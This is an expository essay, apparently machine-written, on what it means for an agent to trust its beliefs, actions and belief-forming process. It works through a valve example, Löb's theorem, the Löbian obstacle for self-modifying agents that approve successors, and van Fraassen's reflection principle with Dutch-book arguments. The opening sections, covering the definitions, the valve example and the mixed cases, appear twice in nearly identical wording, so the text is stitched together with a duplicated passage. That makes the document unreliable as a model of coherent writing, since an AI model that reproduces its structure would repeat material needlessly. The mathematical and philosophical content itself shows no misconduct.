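# What it means for an agent to trust itself: its beliefs, its actions, or the process behind its beliefs

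## What is being asked when we ask whether an agent trusts itself

An agent trusts itself when it takes its own beliefs to be true, acts on them, or has confidence in how it formed them. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions based on them, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Philosophers have mostly discussed self-trust in humans, who can check their senses, memory and reasoning only by using them again. Logicians met a version of the problem when they asked what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Self-trust also matters in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents should reason and decide, because an agent that can rewrite itself needs some reason to keep its current design.

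Writers in these fields don't always mean the same thing by "trust", and an argument can easily begin with one meaning and end with another. A numerical example helps keep the meanings apart.

### The valve

An agent has to judge whether a valve is safe to open. The agent gains 10 for opening a safe valve, loses 40 for opening an unsafe one, and gets 0 for leaving the valve shut. The agent's *credence* (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the valve is safe is 0.9.

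For a credence p, the expected value of opening is 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40. This is positive only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, it is +5.

The agent also has a record of many past valve judgements, and only 70% of those it made with 0.9 confidence were right. Its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence are true, is therefore poor. If this valve is like the earlier ones, the formula should use 0.7, and opening is worth −5. Over ten such valves, the agent would gain 10 seven times and lose 40 three times, for a total loss of 50, whereas it would have expected a gain of 50 from its credences.

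We can now put three questions to the agent.

Does the agent hold that the valve is 90% likely to be safe? This question is about *trust in its beliefs*, which means taking what one believes, or will believe, to be true, or true as often as one's confidence implies. The answer can be no even if the agent's valve-judging routine produces a 0.9, because the agent may not stand by that number, just as a person can have a strong feeling of having locked the door and know not to rely on it. Trust in its beliefs also covers whether the agent holds that, of everything it believes at 0.9, nine claims in ten are true.

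*Trust in action* means that an agent acts on its beliefs, for example by opening the valve, and leaves its later self free to act on its own when it could constrain or change that later self.

*Trust in the process* is an agent's confidence in the way it forms its beliefs, including conclusions it has not yet seen. Asking whether the agent would keep its way of judging valves is a question about this kind of trust.

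Whether an agent trusts itself and whether it should are separate questions. An agent that has never looked at its record may well answer yes whenever it is asked if it trusts itself, and keep losing 5 per valve on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes the same distinction for trust between people. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person trusted, and someone can have good evidence for trusting a person who doesn't deserve it.

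The answers can also come out mixed, and it doesn't take a strange agent to mix them:

- The agent stands by its 0.9 and likes its method, but it works under a rule that two parties must sign off on every valve, and it leaves the valve shut until the other party arrives. It trusts its belief and its process and does not act on them.
- The agent knows its record and puts the real chance at 0.7. This time, though, leaving the valve shut would cost 10. Opening is worth −5, which is the lesser loss, so it opens the valve without standing by the 0.9 at all.
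- The agent's 0.9s really do come true nine times in ten, and it knows this and opens every such valve, for an average of +5. It would still swap its method for one that could tell the safe valves from the unsafe ones, because opening only the safe ones would bring in 9 per valve. It trusts its beliefs, acts on them, and would drop the process tomorrow.

A less clear case is an agent that knows its probability judgements are too high and treats each 0.9 as a 0.7, but keeps using the method, as someone might keep a thermometer that is always off by two degrees. The agent trusts its process only in part if "the process" means the routine that produces the 0.9, but fully if it also includes the correction. I don't think the word "process" is precise enough to settle which is meant, so anyone asking whether the agent trusts its process has to specify.

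## What is being asked when we ask whether an agent trusts itself

An agent trusts itself when it takes its own beliefs to be true, acts on them, or has confidence in the way it formed them. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions based on them, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Philosophers have mostly discussed self-trust in humans, who can check their senses, memory and reasoning only by using them again. Logicians met a version of this problem when they asked what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Self-trust also matters in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents should reason and decide, because an agent that can rewrite itself needs some reason not to change how it forms beliefs and makes decisions.

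Writers in these fields don't always mean the same thing by "trust", and an argument can easily start with one meaning and end with another. A numerical example helps keep the meanings apart.

### The valve

An agent has to judge whether a valve is safe to open. It gains 10 if it opens a safe valve and loses 40 if it opens an unsafe one. If it leaves the valve shut, it gains and loses nothing. The agent's *credence* that the valve is safe, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9.

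For a credence p, the expected value of opening is 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40. This is zero at p = 0.8 and positive only above that. At p = 0.9, the expected value is +5.

The agent has also judged many valves before, and only 70% of the judgements it made with 0.9 confidence were right. Its *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true, is therefore poor. If this valve is like the earlier ones, the formula should use 0.7, which makes opening it worth −5. Opening ten such valves would bring seven gains of 10 and three losses of 40, a net loss of 50, whereas the agent's credences had led it to expect a net gain of 50.

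We can now put three questions to the agent.

Does the agent hold that the valve is 90% likely to be safe? This question is about *trust in its beliefs*, which means taking what one believes, or will believe, to be true, or true as often as one's confidence implies. The agent's credence of 0.9 does not settle the question, because its routine for judging valves can produce a 0.9 that the agent does not stand by, just as a person can have a strong feeling of having locked the door and know not to rely on it. The question also applies to the agent's other beliefs. Does it hold that nine in ten of the claims it believes at 0.9 are true?

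Whether the agent opens the valve is a question of *trust in action*. An agent trusts itself in this sense when it acts on its beliefs, and when it leaves its later self free to act even though it could bind or change that later self.

Whether an agent would keep its way of judging valves is a question about *trust in the process*, which is confidence in the way it forms its beliefs, including conclusions it has not yet seen.

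An agent that has never looked at its record may well answer yes to every question about whether it trusts itself, yet keep losing 5 per valve on average. Whether an agent trusts itself is therefore a separate question from whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* draws the same distinction for trust between people. It treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and someone can have good evidence for trusting a person who doesn't deserve it.

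The answers can also come out mixed, and it doesn't take a strange agent to mix them:

- The agent stands by its 0.9 and is content with its method, but it works under a rule that two parties must sign off on every valve, and it leaves the valve shut until the other party arrives. It trusts its belief and its process and does not act on them.
- The agent knows its record and puts the real chance at 0.7. This time, though, leaving the valve shut would cost 10. Opening is worth −5, which is the lesser loss, so the agent opens the valve without standing by the 0.9 at all.
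- Suppose a different record, on which the agent's 0.9s do come true nine times in ten. The agent knows this and opens every such valve, for an average of +5. It would still swap its method for one that could tell the safe valves from the unsafe ones, because opening only the safe ones would bring in 9 per valve.

The answer is less clear for an agent that knows its probability estimates are too high, treats each 0.9 as a 0.7, and keeps using the method, as someone might keep a thermometer that is always off by two degrees. It trusts its process if "the process" includes the correction, but only in part if the term means just the routine that produces the 0.9, so anyone asking whether the agent trusts its process has to say which they mean.

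### Who trusts whom, about what, and instead of what

The same goes for several other things that the bare question leaves open.

The question depends partly on who trusts whom. The *trustor* is the agent at the moment when it trusts, and the *trustee* is the agent that it trusts. Sometimes they are the same agent at the same moment, as when the agent looks at the probability of 0.9 it now gives a claim and asks whether to rely on it. Often the trustee is the agent's later self, which may have more evidence, may be tired, or may have changed in ways the trustor would not welcome. Someone who hands over her car keys before an evening of drinking trusts her present judgement and distrusts the judgement she will have at midnight. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project by the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski, refers to a "predecessor" that may choose to modify a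 "successor". Demski usually imagines the two as one agent at different times. The project studies when an agent's properties persist even though the agent has chances to change them, and Demski regards self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

We can also ask in what matters an agent trusts itself. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* describes trust as a relation in which a trustor trusts a trustee in respect of a field, and many philosophers include a similar third place, as in "A trusts B to do X." Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, argues that there is also a two-place kind, in which A simply trusts B. He points out that "A relies on B" invites the question "for what?", while "A trusts B" need not. People also say that someone trusts herself without saying in what. This may describe a real ease with oneself, but it is hard to test because no particular failure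 would count against it. For a test we need the three-place form, and the third place can be quite narrow. An agent may be good with pipes but bad with valves, or well calibrated when its confidence is 0.6 but badly overconfident when it is 0.9.

The alternative matters as much and is easier to overlook. Suppose an inspector can find out for certain whether the valve is safe, for a fee of 2. An agent that stands fully by its credence of 0.9 should pay, because it will then open the valve only if it is safe. Its expected gain is 9 less the fee, or 7, compared with 5 for opening the valve straight away, so it should pay any fee up to 4. An agent whose working credence is 0.7 would leave the valve shut if there were no inspector, so it should pay up to 7. Paying a fee of 2 is therefore no sign of self-distrust, but paying 6 is, provided that the agent cares only about the gains and losses in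 the example.

Whether an agent is willing to keep its method likewise depends on the alternatives. Nearly any agent would keep its way of judging valves if the only alternative were a coin toss.

### Conclusions in view and conclusions not yet seen

When the agent considers this valve, it has both its conclusion and the evidence that led to it: the gauge reading, the age of the seal, and the last service date. It can recheck the evidence. If the evidence still supports the conclusion, the agent believes the valve is probably safe, and saying that it also trusts this belief adds little.

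Now suppose the agent must decide tonight whether to let its later self open forty valves tomorrow, based on gauge readings that nobody has taken yet. It has no conclusions to check, so it can only assess the process that will produce them. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) uses the word *endorse* for the attitude it needs. An agent endorses a process when it would adopt the process's conclusions as its own if it knew them. It can therefore endorse tomorrow's judgements without knowing what they will be.

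An agent that endorses a process in advance may also find some of the process's conclusions hard to accept when they arrive. Tomorrow's list may include a valve with a visible crack, marked safe at 0.95. The agent then has to give up either its view of cracked valves or some of its confidence in the process. It would never have faced this conflict if it had looked only at conclusions it had already accepted.

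In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski notes that it is easy to trust someone when you can anticipate precisely everything they will do, but that this is not realistic. It is hardly more realistic for an agent to anticipate itself this way, because if it could work out tonight everything it will conclude tomorrow, it would have no need to think tomorrow. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. In this line of work, to trust an agent is, roughly, to have no wish to modify it, and an agent can meet that condition without knowing what the other will conclude.

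### Trust and mere reliance

Most philosophers of trust hold that trusting is relying with something added, but they disagree about what is added. According to Richard Holton, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, which one can do even while doubting it. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper began much of the modern debate, distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when it fails. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, but a friend who fails to turn up may have betrayed her. Baier's explanation is that we count on people's goodwill, which we cannot do with clocks. Other philosophers drop the distinction between trust and reliance. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low, and nothing more is required.

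Much of what an agent does with its own valve judgements looks like relying on a clock, since it uses the 0.9 and plans around it. A person can feel that she has let herself down, so perhaps something like betrayal is possible within one person. But it would be unwise to make this possibility a condition of self-trust for agents in general, because it is unclear whether a committee or a program could meet it.

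Another feature of trust between people carries over better to an agent and its later self. The trustor accepts some vulnerability and leaves the trustee some discretion, and the more she monitors and constrains him, the less she trusts him. Similarly, an agent can let its later self decide how to set the valves tomorrow, or it can lock the control panel tonight. The definition of trust in action includes the words "when one could bind or change it" because leaving the panel unlocked isn't evidence of trust if the agent had no way to lock it.

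Someone can also act with more trust than their beliefs support. The Stanford entry discusses parents who lend the car to teenagers they half expect to misuse it, in the hope that the trust will make them more responsible. An agent might likewise let its later self decide on a few cheap valves to help that self get better at judging them. An observer who saw only the open panel could mistake this for confidence.

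### Does "trust" add anything?

John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, doubts that the concept of trust is much use. In *On Trust*, he objects to the word "decided" in the sentence "I decided to trust her". He argues that beliefs come from priors and evidence, and that if there seems to be room for a decision, something has probably gone wrong. When someone makes a claim to him, he asks what process led them to make it, and whether that process systematically makes such claims match the world. He more or less ignores an imaginary Alice who says that a drug prevents cancer because she read it in the news, but he takes the claim as strong evidence if Alice is a friend who reviews the methods and statistics of papers. Once he has answered those questions, he finds mostly no further need for the concept of trust.

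His best guess is that other people mean by trust a sort of contract, in which Alice promises to say true things, you promise to believe her, and you will punish her somehow if her claim turns out false. He thinks such contracts seldom work, because many people couldn't keep their side even if they tried, the terms are rarely explicit, and Alice has a reason to hide her mistakes or avoid noticing them. The contract works even less well as an account of self-trust, since the same agent would have to both impose the punishment and suffer it.

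Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. Simpson presents an argument of Lawrence Becker's as the "disappearance of trust" dilemma. If I should believe or rely on others only as far as I have reason to, then trust either is just well-founded expectation or makes me easy to fool. Russell Hardin accepts something close to the first option, holding that "I trust you" and "I believe you are trustworthy" are equivalent. Simpson's own answer is that trust has no single nature and is only sometimes a matter of belief.

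Several readers who replied to Wentworth focused on the part of trust that isn't belief. One pointed out that after you estimate a rope bridge's strength as well as you can, you still have to decide whether to cross. Another took trust to be a willingness to be vulnerable. If you are 95% sure that someone is on your side, you can still choose between a plan that pays off in the 95% of cases and a plan that protects you in the other 5%. Choosing a plan is different from having a credence, even when, as in the valve example, the credence and the payoffs determine which plan is better. "I decided to trust her" makes sense as a description of that choice.

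Wentworth seems to be right about trust in one's beliefs. It is an ordinary belief about a source of information that happens to be oneself. His objection has less force against trust in one's actions, where the agent has something to decide.

Trust in the process is more awkward for him, because his method is to assess processes. This works well enough with Alice, since he can rely on his own judgement while he asks where hers came from. An agent that asks the same question about its own valve judgements can count its record and find the 70%. But it has to remember the cases correctly, recognise which of them resemble this one, and reason soundly from the count, and each of these depends on another part of itself that it has not yet checked.

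## Trust in beliefs that are proved

An agent that believes only what it can prove can check the reasoning behind any belief line by line, rather than rely on a track record. If its axioms are true and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, then everything it believes is true. To trust its beliefs, the agent must also believe that they are all true, which means proving it. The logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb showed that it can't do this unless its beliefs contradict one another.

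Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem for self-modifying agents in the post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. We use his simplification, in which the agent lives in a fixed environment with no uncertainty and has a full description of it, so every question it cares about is mathematical. In the valve example, suppose the agent has all the measurements on file, and a long calculation from them settles whether each valve is safe. The agent may not have time to finish the calculation, but it has all the information it needs, so credences play no part.

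### What a formal system can state about its own proofs

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the natural numbers. We write T for the agent's system and assume that it contains Peano Arithmetic.

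T is about numbers, but it can also express facts about its own proofs. Gödel gave every sentence, and every list of sentences, a code number. "The list with code n is a proof of the sentence with code m" then becomes a statement about n and m that a calculation can settle. "φ is provable in T" becomes the statement that some number n is the code of a proof of φ, which logicians write as □φ.

For the agent to trust its belief in φ, it has to believe that if T proves φ, then φ is true:

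□φ → φ

The *soundness schema* is the family of all such statements, one for every sentence φ. The agent needs a family because its language cannot express "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence. Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences.

An instance of the schema can be true even though T doesn't prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, so every instance of its schema is true too. Self-trust depends on which instances the system itself can prove.

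The corresponding principle for knowledge is harmless. Nobody can know something false, so logicians who study knowledge simply take "if the agent knows φ, then φ" as an axiom. Provability is different because □φ is a definite statement of arithmetic, and T can work out a good deal about it. Löb's theorem needs three such facts:

- **Fact A.** If T proves a sentence X, then T also proves □X. Once a proof exists, T can verify by calculation that it is one.
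- **Fact B.** T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Joining a proof of "if X, then Y" to a proof of X, and adding one line, gives a proof of Y.
- **Fact C.** T proves □X → □□X. This is Fact A again, but now as something T proves about itself.

None of them leads from □X back to X, which is the step that self-trust requires.

### Gödel's theorem and Löb's

The agent might start with something modest. It can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, and it would like to prove that T never proves that 2 + 2 = 5. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a survey of work connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this is equivalent to an instance of the soundness schema, "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", since T proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. It is also equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

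Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove even the modest instance.

Löb's theorem covers the remaining instances, where φ is true or the agent hasn't decided it yet. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So the agent can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ.

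Löb arrived at this by answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and found that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove it and it is therefore true. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence B equivalent to its own *provability*. T proves □B → B, because that is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves B. Raymond Smullyan later restated the theorem for reasoners instead of systems. He called a reasoner modest if it believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" only when it already believes φ.

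### The proof, step by step

Let φ be the sentence "valve 7 is safe", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. We want to show that T then proves φ.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's coding allows us to construct a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then valve 7 is safe". Suppose that L is provable. Then T can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L, it can prove that valve 7 is safe. We are assuming that the agent trusts its proofs about valve 7, so the valve is safe. So if L is provable, valve 7 is safe. That is what L states, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and valve 7 is safe.

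Here is the same argument in full. T proves each line.

1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by Fact A.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by Fact B.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by Fact B again.
5. □L → □□L, by Fact C.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L.
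10. □L, from line 9 by Fact A.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ, whether or not the agent trusts anything. Line 7 introduces the assumption of trust, and four lines later the agent has "proved" that valve 7 is safe without using any measurements. The same proof would work if the valve were cracked. Substituting "2 + 2 = 5" for φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that could prove the whole schema could therefore prove every sentence and its negation.

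### A proof in hand and a proof not yet seen

The agent can still use proofs. Suppose it has written out a proof that valve 7 is safe. The last line of the proof is φ, so the agent believes φ and can open the valve without also assuming that its proofs are sound. It can now prove □φ → φ too, but only trivially, because any conditional follows once its second half has been proved.

The agent can vouch for proofs one at a time. For any particular number n, T can prove "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", because a calculation shows whether n codes such a proof. If it does, T proves φ by that same proof, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, T can prove that it doesn't, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But T can't prove the statement for every n at once, which is the instance of the soundness schema for φ, unless it proves φ. The agent therefore has difficulty only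 when it has to vouch for a proof that it can't go through.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that each change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that we can establish properties of the system even though it changes. This suits cases where the proof is already available, since a checker can examine each one as it arrives. It helps less when an agent has to decide now whether to let a successor make its own decisions, because the successor is useful largely for finding proofs that the agent hasn't found. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, discusses the more general problem of reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent.

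### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) works out what trust in proved beliefs means for an agent that builds other agents. It describes agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the generations form a repeating pattern, like tiles. In a simplified version of the paper's set-up, the agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action serves its goal.

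Let the goal be that nobody opens an unsafe valve. The agent wants to hand forty valves to a successor, which may be its own later self. The successor also runs on T, and it opens a valve exactly when it finds a proof in T that the valve is safe. Before handing over, the agent has to prove that the successor will open only safe valves. It reads the successor's program and reasons about an arbitrary valve:

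1. If the successor opens the valve, it has found a proof in T that the valve is safe. The agent can prove this from the program.
2. If T proves that the valve is safe, then the valve is safe.
3. So if the successor opens the valve, the valve is safe.

The second step is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that instance only for valves it can already prove safe, and it might as well open those itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

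Suppose that valve 23 is cracked and the agent has already proved that it is unsafe. If the successor can search through proofs of any length, the agent still cannot prove that the successor will leave the valve shut. To do so, the agent would have to prove that T never proves "valve 23 is safe". Since T proves that the valve is unsafe, this would amount to proving that T is consistent, which the agent cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

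The successor may still be perfectly reliable. If T is sound, every valve the successor opens will be safe, and the agent can't prove that it will open an unsafe one. But an agent that acts only on proofs must refuse to act when it lacks one.

An agent that reasons in T can approve a successor that uses another system S, provided that T proves the soundness schema for S. S must then be strictly weaker than T. Whenever S proves a sentence, T can prove that S does, and the sentence then follows from the schema, so T proves everything S proves. T also proves that S is consistent, which S cannot prove.

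### Three generations

Let T now be Peano Arithmetic. Adding T's soundness schema to T as new axioms gives a system called T+1, and adding T+1's soundness schema to T+1 gives T+2. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new axioms in T+1 apply only to proofs in T, not to proofs that use the new axioms.

- On Monday, the agent runs on T+2. It can prove that T+1 is sound, so it approves a successor that runs on T+1.
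- On Tuesday, the successor runs on T+1. It can prove that T is sound, so it approves a successor that runs on T.
- On Wednesday, the third agent runs on T. It can't approve another agent that runs on T. It could approve one that uses only finitely many of Peano Arithmetic's axioms, because Peano Arithmetic can prove any such part of itself sound, but that successor would be weaker again.

All three agents have the same goal and the same rule for acting. They differ only in the system they reason in, which is smaller for each successive agent.

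An agent that starts higher up only delays this. It could start at T+100, or at T+ω, a system that contains T+n for every finite n. But the agent at T+ω has to choose a successor at some particular T+n, and from there only finitely many steps remain. Starting even higher leads to the same problem. Logicians index these systems with ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

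The later agents also lose theorems that have nothing to do with trust. In one mathematical game, Hercules cuts heads off a hydra, which grows new ones by a fixed rule after each cut. He always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts in. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras at once. A slightly stronger form of the schema, which says that Peano Arithmetic is sound for statements about an arbitrary number, lets us combine the separate results into the general one. With this form of the schema, Tuesday's agent could prove that Hercules always wins, but Wednesday's agent could not.

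### Whether to deduce or to guess

An agent that acts only on proofs may be unable to justify preferring its own judgement to a coin toss, even though nearly any agent would have that preference. Christiano imagines being such an agent. He makes decisions with a deduction engine and is considering replacing it with a pseudo-random generator of answers, which would save energy.

A commenter replied that this was no problem, because the agent decides by deducing what each choice would lead to. It will deduce that with the replacement its later decisions would be pseudo-random and would almost never turn out best, so it will keep the engine. On this view, the agent trusts the engine by using it to make the choice, and doesn't have to prove its own consistency.

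Christiano answered with an example in which an agent chooses between two boxes. The agent consults its engine, deduces that it will die if it opens box B and get a nickel if it opens box A, and opens box A. This causes no problem, but suppose that before this choice the agent asks whether to use its engine for choices between two boxes or to guess and save the energy. For the engine to be useful, he says, it apparently has to be true that if the engine concludes that opening A is better than opening B, then opening A is better. That has the form □φ → φ. If the engine ever proved it, then by Löb's theorem the engine would also prove that A is better, whatever was in the boxes.

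The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the agent seemed to be using two different decision procedures. The commenter asked why it may simply deduce the consequences when choosing between A and B, but must first establish that deduction is useful when choosing between deducing and guessing.

The commenter is right that the agent needs no separate test of usefulness. But the gap reappears when the agent deduces the consequences of keeping the engine. It can deduce that it will open whichever box the engine picks as better, but to conclude that things will go well, it must also assume that the engine's pick is in fact better. It could avoid this assumption by working out now which box that will be, but then it would already have used the engine and spent the energy. The two choices differ because one depends on a deduction the agent has already made and the other on one it has not yet made.

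Another comment argues that the random generator is at least as bad as the agent's engine, because the agent can prove that the generator yields falsehoods but can't prove that the engine does. A reply accepts this but points out that deduction uses energy, so an agent whose deductions don't help is better off without them. The comparison might be enough if deduction used no energy. Because it does, the agent has to show that the benefit of deducing outweighs the energy used, which the comparison with the generator doesn't show.

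### Two ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for systems in which an agent can approve successors without each generation being weaker than the last. A natural first attempt, which fails, is a sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which has the soundness schema for the next one among its axioms. An agent on T₀ could approve a successor on T₁, which could approve one on T₂, and no system would have its own soundness schema as an axiom. But T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one. So if T₀ proves a sentence φ about valves, T₁ proves it as well, and T₀'s axioms then yield φ. T₀ therefore proves the soundness schema for its own proofs about valves, and by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence about valves, true or false.

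Their first method repairs this by changing the axioms so that Tₙ treats Tₙ₊₁ as trustworthy only if the number n has a certain property. Every number must in fact have the property, and the systems must be able to prove this for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. Each agent can then approve the next, but T₀ can no longer prove that raising the indices always works. One suitable property is that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of set theory that is much stronger than Peano Arithmetic. A calculation can confirm this for any one number, but proving it for all numbers would prove that ZF is consistent.

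This works, but T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that if every number had the property, raising the indices would always succeed and a contradiction would follow. It therefore proves that some number lacks the property, which is equivalent to ZF being inconsistent. This never leads to a contradiction, because the agent never reaches a number that lacks the property. But if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, an agent that wanted assurance that its beliefs are true can approve its successors only by reasoning in a system that proves something false.

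The second method, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, keeps a single system for all generations. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the system has no information about, and, for each sentence φ, an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose the successor has proved that a plan is safe for κ days. The agent can't conclude this itself, but if κ is greater than 0, it can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 days. Trusting a proof replaces κ with κ − 1 in the conclusion, but the successor's axioms are exactly the same as the agent's.

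We can check from outside the system that these axioms are consistent. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. Suppose everything the system proves is true when κ is n. Then if the system proves φ, φ is true with n in place of κ. When κ is n + 1, n is κ − 1, so the axioms hold for n + 1 as well. They therefore hold for every value of κ, and by choosing a large enough κ we can conclude that the agents are safe for as many generations as we like.

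The agent itself can't draw this conclusion. Its axioms are compatible with κ being 0, so it can never prove that κ is greater than 0 and has to carry that condition through its reasoning. It is also unclear what κ would represent to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe these axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't present either system as a realistic account of how an agent would think. They show technical ways for an agent to get around the obstacle, but admit in their paper's abstract that "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed".

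Others have questioned the assumptions that produce the obstacle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely syntactic logic is a poor model of how an agent reasons, and that the problem starts from a wrong definition of trust. Christiano suggested adding "probably" to the statement that the engine is right, and asked what would follow for an agent that was only 99% confident of its own correctness. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors.

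## Trust in beliefs that come in degrees

An agent that reasons with credences doesn't expect all its beliefs to be true. If it gives each of forty valves a 0.9 chance of being safe, it expects about four of them to be unsafe. Trust in its beliefs therefore has to mean something weaker than the soundness schema. The agent can hold that a claim it believes at 0.9, or will believe at 0.9 tomorrow, is 90% likely to be true.

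### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the part about tomorrow into a rule of rationality in "Belief and the Will", a paper of 1984. Let Cr₀ be the agent's credences tonight and Cr₁ its credences tomorrow. Its *conditional credence* Cr₀(A | B) is its credence in A on the supposition that B, which equals Cr₀(A and B) divided by Cr₀(B). Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes van Fraassen's *reflection principle* as

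Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

An agent's credence in A tonight should be r, on the supposition that its credence in A tomorrow will be r. Suppose the agent will read a gauge tomorrow to check whether a valve is safe. It thinks there is a 90% chance of a normal reading, which would leave its credence that the valve is safe at 0.95, and a 10% chance of a low reading, which would leave it at 0.45. If the agent obeys the principle, its credence tonight is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. For any agent that obeys the principle, tonight's credence is the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, it would have to become more confident now.

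### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent when it makes them but together guarantee a loss.

Take an agent that knows only 70% of its 0.9s come true. Tonight it thinks there is a 50% chance that its credence in the valve's safety will be 0.9 tomorrow, when the gauge will impress it and it will ignore its record. On the supposition that this happens, it now gives the valve a 0.7 chance of being safe, although the reflection principle requires 0.9. A bookmaker who knows all this can offer three bets:

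1. Tonight, the agent sells a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if the valve is safe. The sale is off unless the agent's credence tomorrow is 0.9.
2. Also tonight, the agent takes an even bet on its own credence. It wins 0.10 if its credence tomorrow is 0.9 and loses 0.10 otherwise.
3. Tomorrow, if its credence is 0.9, the agent buys back the same ticket for 0.90.

If its credence turns out to be 0.9, the agent has sold a ticket for 0.70 and bought it back for 0.90, so it loses 0.20 whether or not the valve is safe. It also wins 0.10 on the second bet. If its credence turns out to be anything else, it loses 0.10 on the second bet and the other bets don't take place. Either way it loses 0.10 overall. In general, the sure loss is the gap between r and the conditional credence, here 0.2, multiplied by the chance that tomorrow's credence will be r.

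David Lewis had already used bets made at different times to defend *conditionalization*, the rule that an agent that learns E, and nothing more, should adopt its earlier conditional credences given E. Most Bayesians want to keep that rule. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) explains that such arguments are controversial partly because they seem to prove too much, and that the main example is the reflection principle.

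The agent might escape this argument because the bookmaker can guarantee a loss only if the agent is right about its own credences. If it could have a credence of 0.9 tomorrow and fail to notice, it might not make the third bet, and its loss would no longer be certain. Michael Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that without such assumptions of infallibility, an agent that conditionalizes but violates the reflection principle faces no sure loss. Van Fraassen (2023), commenting on Rescorla's work in *Reflection and conditionalization*, points out that Rescorla also uses a weakened concept of sure loss.

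### Forgetting, and a drug

Some violations of the principle seem reasonable. In an example by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You expect to have forgotten this by some later date, when your only evidence will be that you eat spaghetti on 10% of evenings. You are therefore certain that your later credence in having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle requires your credence to be 0.1 now, even though the plate is in front of you.

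Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, examined the principle and the betting arguments for it. He imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take it, the principle requires you to already be 99% confident that you can fly.

The diner is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Tonight she would pay 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if she is eating spaghetti, and later she would sell it for 0.10. She would lose 0.89, even though her only failing is a poor memory.

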